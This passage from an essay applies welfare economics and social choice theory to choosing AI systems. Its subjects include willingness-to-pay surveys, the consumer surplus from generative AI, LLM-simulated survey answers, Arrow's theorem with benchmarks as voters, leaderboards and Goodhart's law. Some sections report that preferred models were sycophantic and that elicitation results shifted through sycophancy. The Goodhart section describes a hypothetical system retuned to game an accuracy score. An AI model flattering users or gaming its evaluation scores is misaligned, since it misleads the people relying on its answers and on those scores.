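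Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet argued for using money metrics but giving absolute priority to the worst off, because otherwise some transfers from better-off to worse-off people would not count as improvements.

Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, dispute the assumption, shared by both sides, that a good rule must approve every transfer from richer to poorer. A transfer can move credits to someone who has little use for them, which makes the distribution more equal but also more wasteful. They require approval only for transfers that waste nothing. They prove that a social ranking that meets this and four other conditions must be based on money metrics. Any standard way of combining these metrics is acceptable, including those that favour the worse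 off.

I find their reply to the credits example convincing, because the poorer person would rather have $3 in cash. But one of their conditions already assumes that a scale like the money metric can show who is better off. Their theorem also leaves the office to decide how much priority to give poorer people.

### When no sum is enough

Sometimes no amount of money makes up for a loss. Suppose a person has an income of $20,000 and their utility from money is −20,000/income. Their utility is then −1, and it would rise toward 0 but never reach it as their income grew. Suppose they then suffer a loss of 1.5, perhaps from an eviction after a wrong answer about housing benefit. Even unlimited money would leave their utility below −1.5, so no payment could restore it to −1. Yet they would pay at most $12,000 to prevent the loss, because paying that much would leave them $8,000 to live on and a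 utility of −2.5, the same as after the eviction.

Hammond calls such losses individual catastrophes and concludes that money metrics are at best incomplete measures of welfare. An office that expects some such losses can limit how often they happen, as it could with harms it did not want to put a price on.

Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, argues against reducing everything to one metric, even with weights that favour the worst off. Such weights can correct only for the unequal distribution of what the metric measures, but people also care about how opportunities are distributed and whether citizens can treat each other as equals. Thoma is discussing a measure of well-being, but the argument also applies to money.

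They may also care about who bears a risk. Thoma imagines a population of ten million and two policies. One exposes everybody to an extra 0.002% risk of a serious loss, and the other exposes a thousand people to an extra 10% risk of the same loss. The first policy would harm about 200 people and the second about 100, but some people would still choose the first because it spreads the risk. The office faces a similar choice if one system makes slightly more errors overall but the other concentrates its errors on second-language claimants.

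Thoma's other worry is political. Reasonable people disagree about what well-being is and how to weight its parts, and an expert who presents a single total has settled these questions without showing the public how. Elected officials may then find it hard to go against a figure that looks scientific. Thoma would give the public several metrics to debate, while accepting that officials must ultimately make the trade-offs. The office can follow this advice with little extra work by publishing the sums for each group of claimants, and the risks each group bears, next to any total.

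### Markets, real offers and surveys

Economists can learn what something is worth to people from what they buy, from offers with real money, or from surveys. Purchases involve real money but cover only what people pay for. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* reports on an October 2026 working paper by Mark Egan and colleagues, who studied card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of the 82 million consumers in their main sample paid for at least one of these services. Between 20% and 45% of a provider's customers were still paying a year later. The records leave out free users and company accounts and don't show why anyone subscribed or left.

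A summary in Russian, UA.News' *Гарвард*, reports that a 10% price rise cuts demand by an estimated 46%. Customers who cancel can switch to a rival or a free version, so this figure mostly reflects how much better the paid service is than the next best option. It doesn't show that AI is worth little more than its price.

Researchers can also create a small market. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a participant states the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant buys at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Someone who overstates their maximum risks paying more than the item is worth to them, and someone who understates it risks missing a bargain, so participants do best by stating their true maximum.

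*Creative destruction* (2026) uses random prices to measure gains on both sides of a market. People who design a game with an AI coding agent state what they would pay to keep the job rather than skip it, and players state what they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of a basic one. In the experiment in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), participants were willing to give up $0.85 of a $3 payment for ChatGPT's help producing the content.

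Surveys can reach far more people and cover systems that nobody sells yet. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which, then state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, between $0 and $10. Compared with the standard version, participants would pay $0.43 a week more for one trained on their own earlier ratings and $0.33 more for one trained on everyone's ratings together. The personal version therefore added only about 10 cents, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

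The experiment used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which gives people a reason to be honest only if they might have to buy, but nobody had to pay these sums. The version participants priced highest was also the one they rated highest 72% of the time, which suggests that the two answers reflect something in common. However, the preferred versions were also more sycophantic: they flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willingness to pay shows what people want at the time, which may not be what is good for them. Similarly, a claimant who doesn't know that C's answers are often wrong may see no reason to pay for B.

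### Can survey answers be trusted?

People may answer differently when no money will change hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a gap between opinions and actions among 654 people who read part of a short story. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower, but they would pay and work just as much as the other readers to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

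Answers about money can be more reliable. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) asked people how much money they would accept to go without various digital goods. They compared this method with experiments in which participants had to give up Facebook to get the money. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Free digital goods promote wellbeing* (2018), the methods agreed. This agreement is reassuring for a familiar service, but a claimant may find it harder to value a system they have never used.

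The question also has to use the right starting point, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Income explains only part of this gap. With the logarithmic utility function, someone on $50,000 who would accept $1,500 a year to give up a service would pay about $1,456 to get it, a difference of 3%. A larger gap needs another explanation, such as the lack of a good substitute. If claimants already have B, the better service, and the office wants to save money by switching to C, it should ask what they would accept to give up B, because asking what they would pay to keep it assumes they have no claim to it.

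A scope test checks whether people value more of a good thing at least as highly as less of it. In a water-quality survey that Alexander and Kling later gave to language models, American households voted on policies that would raise their taxes for five years. On average, they valued the higher of two minimum standards for their local rivers and lakes at $492 a year and the lower one at $217, which passes the test. But they valued the higher standard at only $463 when it covered a region about 25 times larger that included their local area. The drop is within sampling error, and the sizes of the local areas varied, but households apparently placed no extra value on the much larger improvement.

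### What users gain from generative AI

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. A free chatbot can produce a large surplus while adding almost nothing to national income. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed American users of such tools twice. Each respondent was offered one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange. The researchers fitted a logit curve to the answers to estimate the share of users who would refuse each sum. The area under this curve up to $500 is the mean value per user.

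| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Users in the United States | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places. For comparison, it puts worldwide consumer spending on these tools at $14.2 billion in 2025. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate of the surplus, in Hindustan Times' *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. The newest estimate, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The number of users grew between March and July, but the average value per user fell slightly.

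The totals depend heavily on people who place a very high value on these tools. Half of users would give them up for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap each person's value at $500 and call this conservative. But a logit curve with their median and mean implies that raising the cap to $1,000 would increase the mean to about $200 and the total by about 60%. With no cap, the area under the curve would be infinite. The growth from one survey to the next is therefore more informative than the size of the total, provided that respondents' errors stayed about the same.

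Collis reported that only 55.9% of users in the first survey would turn down $1 to give up the tools for a month. The other 44% may have got almost nothing from the tools or may not have taken the question seriously, and a single yes-or-no answer can't show which.

A buyer also can't use these surveys to choose between systems, because the questions are about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $100 to give them all up might switch from one to another for $1. Kirk and colleagues' figure of $0.43 a week is closer to what a buyer needs, since it comes from comparing two versions of the same model.

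A gain to consumers can also be someone else's loss. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates AI agents that buy on a person's behalf from two competing sellers. Under one arrangement, consumer surplus was 20.14 units higher than under another, but sellers' profits were 14.51 lower, so most of the consumers' gain came from the sellers and the combined gain was only 5.64 (figures are rounded). Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their estimates leave out producers and side effects such as lost expertise.

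### A survey answered by language models

Some firms ask language models survey questions like these instead of asking people. Alexander and Kling tested whether the models' answers make sense when nobody knows the correct ones. They gave the water-quality survey to six models and asked each to advise a household of four whether to vote for a policy. They varied the improvement, the area it covered, the household's income and the annual tax, from $20 to $3,000. They collected ten answers to every question, for a total of 16,200 votes.

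The first test was whether support fell as the tax rose. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. A higher tax hardly changed these two models' votes, so the votes can't show what the policies are worth. Support from Claude Sonnet 5 fell to zero at $3,000, and support from GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 8%.

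These two newest models also passed every other theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. They valued a larger improvement at least as highly as a smaller one contained within it, valued a distant area less than the household's own, and did not value a policy less when the household was richer. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, valued the whole region less than the local area inside it in five of eight comparisons. Some tests were easy to pass because a model that still favoured a policy at $3,000 had no measurable upper limit.

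Yet the newest models' values were far from people's. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human figures, and Terra's about six times. People valued the ambitious local standard at $492 a year, while Sonnet 5's figure was $1,808 and Terra's was $3,156. The models' values also rose faster with income than people's usually do.

The tests can't detect this kind of error because they only compare a model's answers with each other. If a set of values passes every test, the same values multiplied by six will also pass, because support still falls as the tax rises and a larger improvement is still worth more than a smaller one. A model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing anything in the scenario. The human figures come from a survey, so they aren't a perfect standard, but a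 sixfold difference would change many decisions about what to fund.

When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000 every time. Its figures were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before answering. The flat voting curves may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. Alexander and Kling plan to test this by swapping the order of the options.

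The errors in AI-simulated shoppers' estimates can vary widely between products. Market Business News' *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* describes a study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger that compared simulated answers with bids from people who might have had to buy the products. The simulated shoppers' average willingness to pay was about 86% too high for a chocolate product but only 3% too high for a glass bottle. Even for the bottle, the spread of simulated answers differed enough from that of the human bids to lead to a different pricing outcome.

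Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o played the part of each of their participants. Overall, it ranked the four versions much as people did. But even after seeing a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess and 69% for the person's own ratings. An office that relied on simulated claimants might learn that most people prefer B, but it would not know which claimants would be worse off after the switch or how much compensation they would need.

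## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

So far the office has priced a wrong answer at $20, as if everyone agreed. Suppose the managers price it at $8 and the claimants at $60, while both accept the same prices for referrals and waiting. The managers then prefer C and the claimants prefer A. At the average price of $34, B ranks first, although it is neither group's first choice.

| System | Expected loss at $8 per error | Expected loss at $60 | Expected loss at $34 |
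|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.66 | **$2.70** | $2.18 |
| B | $0.89 | $2.97 | **$1.93** |
| C | **$0.785** | $4.945 | $2.865 |

Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one under a given set of preferences. If the office buys B, the managers' regret is 10.5 cents per question and the claimants' is 27 cents. Either side would have much more regret if the office bought the other side's first choice. The managers' regret from A is 87.5 cents, and the claimants' regret from C is about $2.25.

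B is a fair compromise in at least one sense, because both sides would prefer it to a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss would cost the managers 44 cents on average and the claimants $1.12. A worse middle option could fail this test.

But an average can also hide a conflict, so the office should ask why the two prices differ. The managers may have counted only the staff time spent correcting mistakes, and the claimants only the rent they couldn't pay. In that case the office should add the two figures, because they cover separate parts of the harm. The total would be $68, and the best system at that price is A. Averaging makes more sense when both sides are estimating the whole harm. Even then, if they disagree because nobody knows what happens to misinformed claimants, the office would learn more by following up a hundred of them than by averaging the two estimates. A group that expects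 the office to average also has a reason to exaggerate.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging the two prices gives the same result as averaging the two sides' losses. The best-known argument for combining preferences this way is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but later writers gave correct proofs.

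The theorem concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

- Each person has a utility function and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability).
- The group's preferences also follow expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is called Pareto indifference.

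It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

These premises don't rule out a zero or negative weight. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This condition makes all the weights positive if people's utilities can occur in every combination. If the ranking must also stay the same when people swap places, the weights are equal.

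To see why the result is a sum, suppose B gave each side the utility it would expect from a coin toss between A and C. Everyone would be indifferent between B and the toss, so the group would be too. The group's utility from B would then be halfway between its utilities from A and C. The same reasoning applies to lotteries with any probabilities, and only a weighted sum of the sides' utilities is consistent with all of them.

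This reasoning excludes some ideas of fairness. If helping one claimant is as good as helping another, the group must be indifferent between helping the first outright and tossing a coin to decide. Many people would think the coin toss fairer, which gives them a reason to reject the second premise.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when they don't. Suppose the managers support a new system because they are sure it will refer fewer questions, and the claimants support it because they are sure it will refer more. Their agreement is a poor reason to buy it, since at least one side is wrong. By contrast, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the conclusion still holds approximately under small departures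 from the Pareto premise, when the group nearly follows unanimous preferences.

Some AI researchers use the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that even someone who accepts this as an ideal may often do better with another rule in practice.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

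The theorem doesn't supply the weights. We can multiply the claimants' utility function by ten without changing their preferences, and the sum would then mostly reflect those preferences. Measuring utility in dollars fixes the scale but tends to assign larger numbers to richer people's gains.

Sometimes the choice doesn't depend on the exact weights. If the claimants' price gets a weight of w and the managers' price gets the rest, the combined price is $8 + $52w. B is the best system for any w between about 5% and 74%.

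Another option is to score each side's worst system 0 and its best 1. B then scores 0.88 with each side, for a total of 1.76, compared with 1 for A or C. This scale is questionable, though, because it gives the same weight to a person who barely cares which system wins as to one whose rent depends on it.

Harsanyi's encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) distinguishes comparing levels of utility ("claimants are worse off than managers") from comparing differences ("claimants would gain more from A than managers would lose"). Adding utilities requires comparing differences, while the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society mainly by its worst-off members requires comparing levels.

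Harsanyi suggests treating everyone's utility as the same function of their circumstances and the personal characteristics that determine how those circumstances affect them. A manager who wants to know how bad a missed payment is for a claimant would therefore imagine having the claimant's upbringing and temperament as well as their bank balance. Harsanyi expected people to make significant mistakes in these comparisons, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but argued that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. His example of a truly hard case was judging how much others enjoy an obscure form of abstract art, which is much harder to imagine than missing a rent payment.

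### Arrow's theorem, with benchmark tasks as voters

Anyone who distrusts these comparisons can try to use only rankings. But in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all five of the conditions below. The voters can also be tasks in a benchmark, because the results of each task rank the models, and each ranking can count as one vote.

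| Condition | With tasks as voters |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any pattern of results |
| Social ordering | The overall ranking is complete and has no cycles |
| Weak Pareto | A model that beats another on every task ranks above it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task always decides the order |

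Majority comparisons, which rank one model above another if it wins on more tasks, can produce cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from older models' results on formal logic questions, with three metrics in place of tasks. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They searched over sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

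Borda counts avoid cycles but violate independence, so adding a model can change the order of the others. On world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on the same three metrics and then added Llama 2. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped one place on speed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

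Arrow's conditions may not suit benchmarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes an objection that the philosopher Susan Hurley raised about moral criteria. She argued that a criterion's ranking of the options is fixed, whereas people can change their minds, so a rule for combining criteria need not work for every possible ranking. This objection is a good one for a single finished table of results, but a leaderboard has to apply its rule to new models and tasks, whose results nobody knows in advance.

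### Ways around the theorem

If certain patterns of rankings never occur, majority comparisons can meet the other four conditions. Gordienko and colleagues examine three restrictions that make this possible. The best known, single-peakedness, requires that the options fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

The office's systems fit on such a line, from A, the most cautious, through B to C. Given the prices already agreed for referrals and waiting, no one ranks B last, whatever price they put on an error. With an odd number of voters, majority comparisons then can't form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. But a consistent ranking can still be unfair. If three managers price an error at $8 and two claimants price it at $60, using the median price selects C, and the claimants' views have no effect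 on the result. Using the average price of $28.80 selects B.

Another restriction, group separability, requires that any set of three or more options can be split into two blocks so that each voter ranks everything in one block above everything in the other. Voters may disagree about which block is better. The last restriction, near-agreement, requires that no two voters disagree about more than one pair of options.

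Gordienko and colleagues tested these restrictions on 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one restriction held in all 57 subjects. The restrictions are sufficient for a consistent ranking but not necessary. Majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because four of the six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy. With two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, rankings were consistent in 99.94% of cases, largely because the two accuracy measures agreed and formed a majority. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, rankings were consistent in 80.84% of cases. A consistent ranking can therefore result from counting the same attribute twice.

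When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, the buyer can take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from that group according to their own priorities. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, another benchmark collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had one model that beat every other. In 18 of the remaining 19, taking the smallest group shortened the list.

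The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to use more information than rankings contain. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another helps only if those strengths can be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the rules that different kinds of comparison make possible.

| What we can compare between people | A rule this allows |
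|---|---|
| Levels of welfare | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off (maximin) |
| Gains and losses | Choose the option with the largest total |
| Who is below a fixed threshold | Choose the option that leaves the fewest people below it |

Benchmark scores show how much systems differ, but to add the scores up, someone must still decide whether a percentage point in law is worth as much as one in mathematics.

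### Four rules and four winners

Suppose an office has four other systems to choose from, and it knows the average yearly loss from errors and delays for three groups of claimants.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of claimants) | $1 | $2 | $3 | $5 |
| Group 2 (20%) | $20 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
| Group 3 (20%) | $20 | $18 | $10 | $5 |
| Majority comparisons | **beats all** | beats R and S | beats S | beats none |
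| Borda count (3, 2, 1 or 0 points per claimant) | 1.8 | **2.0** | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average loss | $8.60 | $5.40 | **$4.60** | $5.00 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | $12.67 | $8.31 | $5.35 | **$5.00** |

P wins every majority comparison by 60% to 40%, although it saves each member of the largest group only $1 compared with Q and costs each member of Group 2 $17 more. The Borda count partly reflects the size of these losses because Groups 2 and 3 rank P last, but it would also rank P above Q if the suppliers of R and S withdrew. The average takes the sizes of the losses into account, provided that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

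A power mean gives larger losses extra influence. If group g has a share w_g of the people and a loss of s_g, it is

M_p = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p rises, the result moves towards the largest loss in any group, so at very high p, effectively only the worst-off group counts. The choice between R and S changes at about p = 1.55.

The same choice arises in the dispute between managers and claimants. If the two sides' losses get equal weight, B has the lowest power mean at p = 1 and p = 2. At p = 3, A does, because the claimants have the larger losses and A reduces them from $2.97 to $2.70.

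### Asking how much priority to give the worst off

Someone therefore has to choose p, and few people could name a figure. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose finding it with adaptive questions, each a choice between two outcomes that tie at some value of p. For example, a person who picks S over R in the table has a p above 1.55.

Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, but not on people. It needed at most about 10 questions on average and never more than 25, but the result depended on where the search started. In a disaster-relief scenario, the search ended close to the ordinary average for all four models when it started at p = 1, and at a value that gives more priority to the worst off when it started at the other extreme.

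The method therefore quickly produced a precise number that depended partly on the questions. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since the models may have taken the opening questions as a hint about what the user wanted. They suggest mixing in random dilemmas. An office that used the method with claimants could start half of them at one end and half at the other, then check whether the two groups' results agree.

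### What 837 crowdworkers wanted from a hiring model

The invented groups have clear boundaries, but people who disagree in practice may not divide into the groups an office expects. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, used people's choices to look for groups among them. In December 2022, they asked 837 US crowdworkers 20 questions about which of two job-matching models was better. Each question listed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them and what each model had predicted. The two models' predictions differed for only two of the ten applicants.

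Yokota and Nakao fitted a logit model to each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued each of seven metrics. Four measured performance: accuracy, precision, sensitivity (the share of hired applicants the hiring model picked) and specificity (the share of rejected applicants it correctly predicted). The other three measured fairness. Disparate impact compares how often the model picks Black and White applicants, and equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among those who were hired. Their version of counterfactual fairness is the share of all applicants who have high expertise and whom the model picks.

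They then sorted the participants into five clusters with similar values.

| Cluster | People | What they valued |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 377 and 368 | No clear preference on fairness; opposite views on precision and specificity |
| C | 41 | Equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness, but not disparate impact |
| D | 29 | Low values for equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness |
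| E | 22 | Disparate impact and specificity, but not equality of opportunity |

In the paper's results section, cluster A favours specificity and cluster B favours precision, but a later passage reverses the two. Either way, averaging the two clusters would largely cancel their opposite views and describe a person who hardly cares about either metric. Averaging everyone would also give little influence to the 92 people in the three small clusters, as Yokota and Nakao warn.

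Protecting those small clusters would not be the same as protecting racial minorities. Of the study's 92 non-White participants, 77 were in the two large clusters. Cluster E had a higher proportion of non-White members than the whole sample, but that was only four people, compared with about 2.4 expected at the sample's rate.

The sample was far from representative. Of the participants, 89% were White, all had jobs and 94.8% said they had developed a machine-learning model. The metrics also overlap. A model that correctly picks one more Black applicant improves both sensitivity and equality of opportunity, so it's hard to tell which one a person cares about. Twenty choices are very few for estimating seven such preferences. Yokota and Nakao also generated the differing predictions at random, so participants may have faced trade-offs that no real model would present.

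The apparent indifference to fairness may partly come from the method. Disparate impact is a ratio, and 1 means equal treatment. Someone who wants equality would welcome a rise from 0.5 to 1 but not a rise from 1 to 2. The logit model can fit only a linear effect of the ratio, so it could estimate that this person has no preference.

### Two electorates with the same leaderboard

A ranking can hide disagreement even when it includes everyone's votes. LMArena, a popular leaderboard, has users pick the better of two models' answers. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes, which gives each language model one quality score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores.

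*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of users ranking six models, a to f. In the first set, 60% of users rank the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second set has ten equal-sized groups with varied rankings, but everyone ranks a, b or c first and f fourth.

In both sets, for any two models, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only these results, so it produces the same leaderboard, from a to f, for both. Users who try the top three models will all find their favourite in the second set, but 40% of those in the first will find only the three they like least.

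Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability, which requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top k models. The first set violates this for the top three, because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, and the limit is 33%. Moving f into the top three fixes this. To find such groups of users, they ask each user for several comparisons, choosing the questions partly based on earlier answers.

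The tests used simulated users based on LMArena data, with 20 models and 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability in the top four or five places when users' preferences clustered closely by category. Both new methods satisfied it everywhere. Their proven guarantee is much weaker, because it allows about 64 times the permitted share of dissatisfied users in a full ranking. It rules out nothing on a list of 20 models, so the evidence for the methods comes from the simulations.

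Proportional representation would go further by giving larger groups more places. In the first set, a top five of a, b, c, d and f satisfies local stability. A proportional top five would replace d with e, giving the 40% two places. Haghtalab and colleagues leave such stronger guarantees to future work, partly because comparisons between models may not contain enough information to check them.

A list like this is useful to people who will try several models, but a buyer who took third place to mean "third best for most people" might choose f, which 60% of users consider the worst. The leaderboard should therefore show which users favour each model. The benefits office has a different problem, because it plans to buy only one system. If it can afford two contracts, it could accommodate both sides by buying A and C and letting each claimant choose between a careful service and a fast one.

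### Vetoes and guaranteed floors

When there is only one place to fill, a group that keeps losing may ask for a veto or a guaranteed minimum. One argument for this is that some groups have much more to lose than others. In the table of four systems, a rule that no group may lose more than $10 a year excludes P and Q. The office could then choose R, which has the lowest average loss of the remaining systems. The largest group would lose only $2 more per person than under P.

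A floor can also bring in facts that rankings leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving money from Peter to Paul. If each prefers to have more, their preferences are the same whether the money goes from rich Peter to poor Paul or from poor Peter to rich Paul. A rule based only on preferences must treat the two transfers alike, but an office that guarantees poor claimants a minimum can treat them differently.

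Vetoes protect whatever is already in place, which is a serious drawback. If the office now uses C, the managers can keep it by vetoing A and B, while the claimants' veto over new systems doesn't help them. If every group has a veto, the office can make only the changes that nobody opposes, which doesn't settle the choice between A, B and C. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even vetoes limited to people's own private affairs can conflict with what everyone prefers.

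A floor has the same weakness as a hard limit on error rates. Lowering the maximum loss from $10 to $5 would force the office to choose S. The average loss would rise by 40 cents, but the office would have to choose S even if it rose by $40. A rule that only counts the people below the floor also treats someone just below it the same as someone far below it.

Vetoes make sense only for decisions that mainly affect one person, such as whether the chatbot may read a claimant's medical file. By default, it should not be allowed to. Floors are better suited to harms that the office did not want to put a value on, such as permanently losing a benefit. For everything else, a weighted sum or a power mean lets a large enough gain to one group outweigh a small loss to another.

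Someone still has to set the weights and the floor, and the managers are a party to the dispute. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of an AI system's development, and that people should set those weights democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. They don't test such a council. A council at the benefits office could leave the claimants' exact weight undecided, because B is best at any weight between 5% and 74%. It could instead spend its time deciding how many permanent losses to allow.

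## What happens when the score becomes a target

So far the office has used scores only to compare systems that already exist, which limits the damage a bad score can do. If the office ranks A, B, C and D by the share of questions answered correctly, it buys C, whose expected loss is 37.5 cents per question higher than B's. Even A, the worst choice, would cost only 53 cents more per question than B.

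Vendors can change the systems being compared. Suppose the office announces that it will buy whichever system answers the largest share of questions correctly. B's vendor then retunes B to answer the 8% of questions it used to refer, and B gets half of them right.

| System | Answered correctly | Wrong answers | Referrals | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 2% | 20% | $1.90 |
| B | 88% | 4% | 8% | **$1.37** |
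| B, retuned | **92%** | 8% | 0% | $1.69 |

The retuned system overtakes C's 90% and wins the contract, although its expected loss is 32 cents higher than before. Of A and B, the system with the higher score had the lower loss, so an office that had seen only those two would have thought the score a good guide. But retuning B raised both its score and its loss. This is overoptimisation, because the vendor has raised the score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure starts to get worse.

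Even if the vendor got only a tenth of the extra questions right, the share answered correctly would rise to 88.8%, while the expected loss would rise to $2.33. Kalai and colleagues found that most language-model benchmarks reward guessing in the same way. A vendor trying to maximize such a score would do best to answer every question, including those that should be referred under the office's 70% threshold.

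### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

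Regressional Goodhart happens because a score contains noise, so the top scorer has usually been lucky. Suppose the versions of B that a vendor could submit answer 88% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A test of 500 questions adds a random error of about 1.5 points. On average, 2²/(2² + 1.5²), or 64%, of a version's lead over the average is then real. A version that scores 93% in the test will probably manage about 91.2% in use, but the top scorer still has the highest expected accuracy.

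Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the score and the goal went together. B answered 12 questions per 100 that A referred and got 10 of them right. The vendor then pushed B to answer harder questions, and only half of those answers were right. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

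In causal Goodhart, the score is correlated with the goal, but raising the score does not advance the goal. For example, claimants who get a right answer may end the conversation sooner. If the office rewards short conversations, a vendor can cut claimants off after three messages without improving any answers. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the score on purpose, such as a vendor who obtains the office's test questions and trains its system on them.

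How much harm follows depends partly on how large the score's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that long-tailed errors, where a few are enormous, favour harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the expected goal among options that score above a high level m is roughly

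m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

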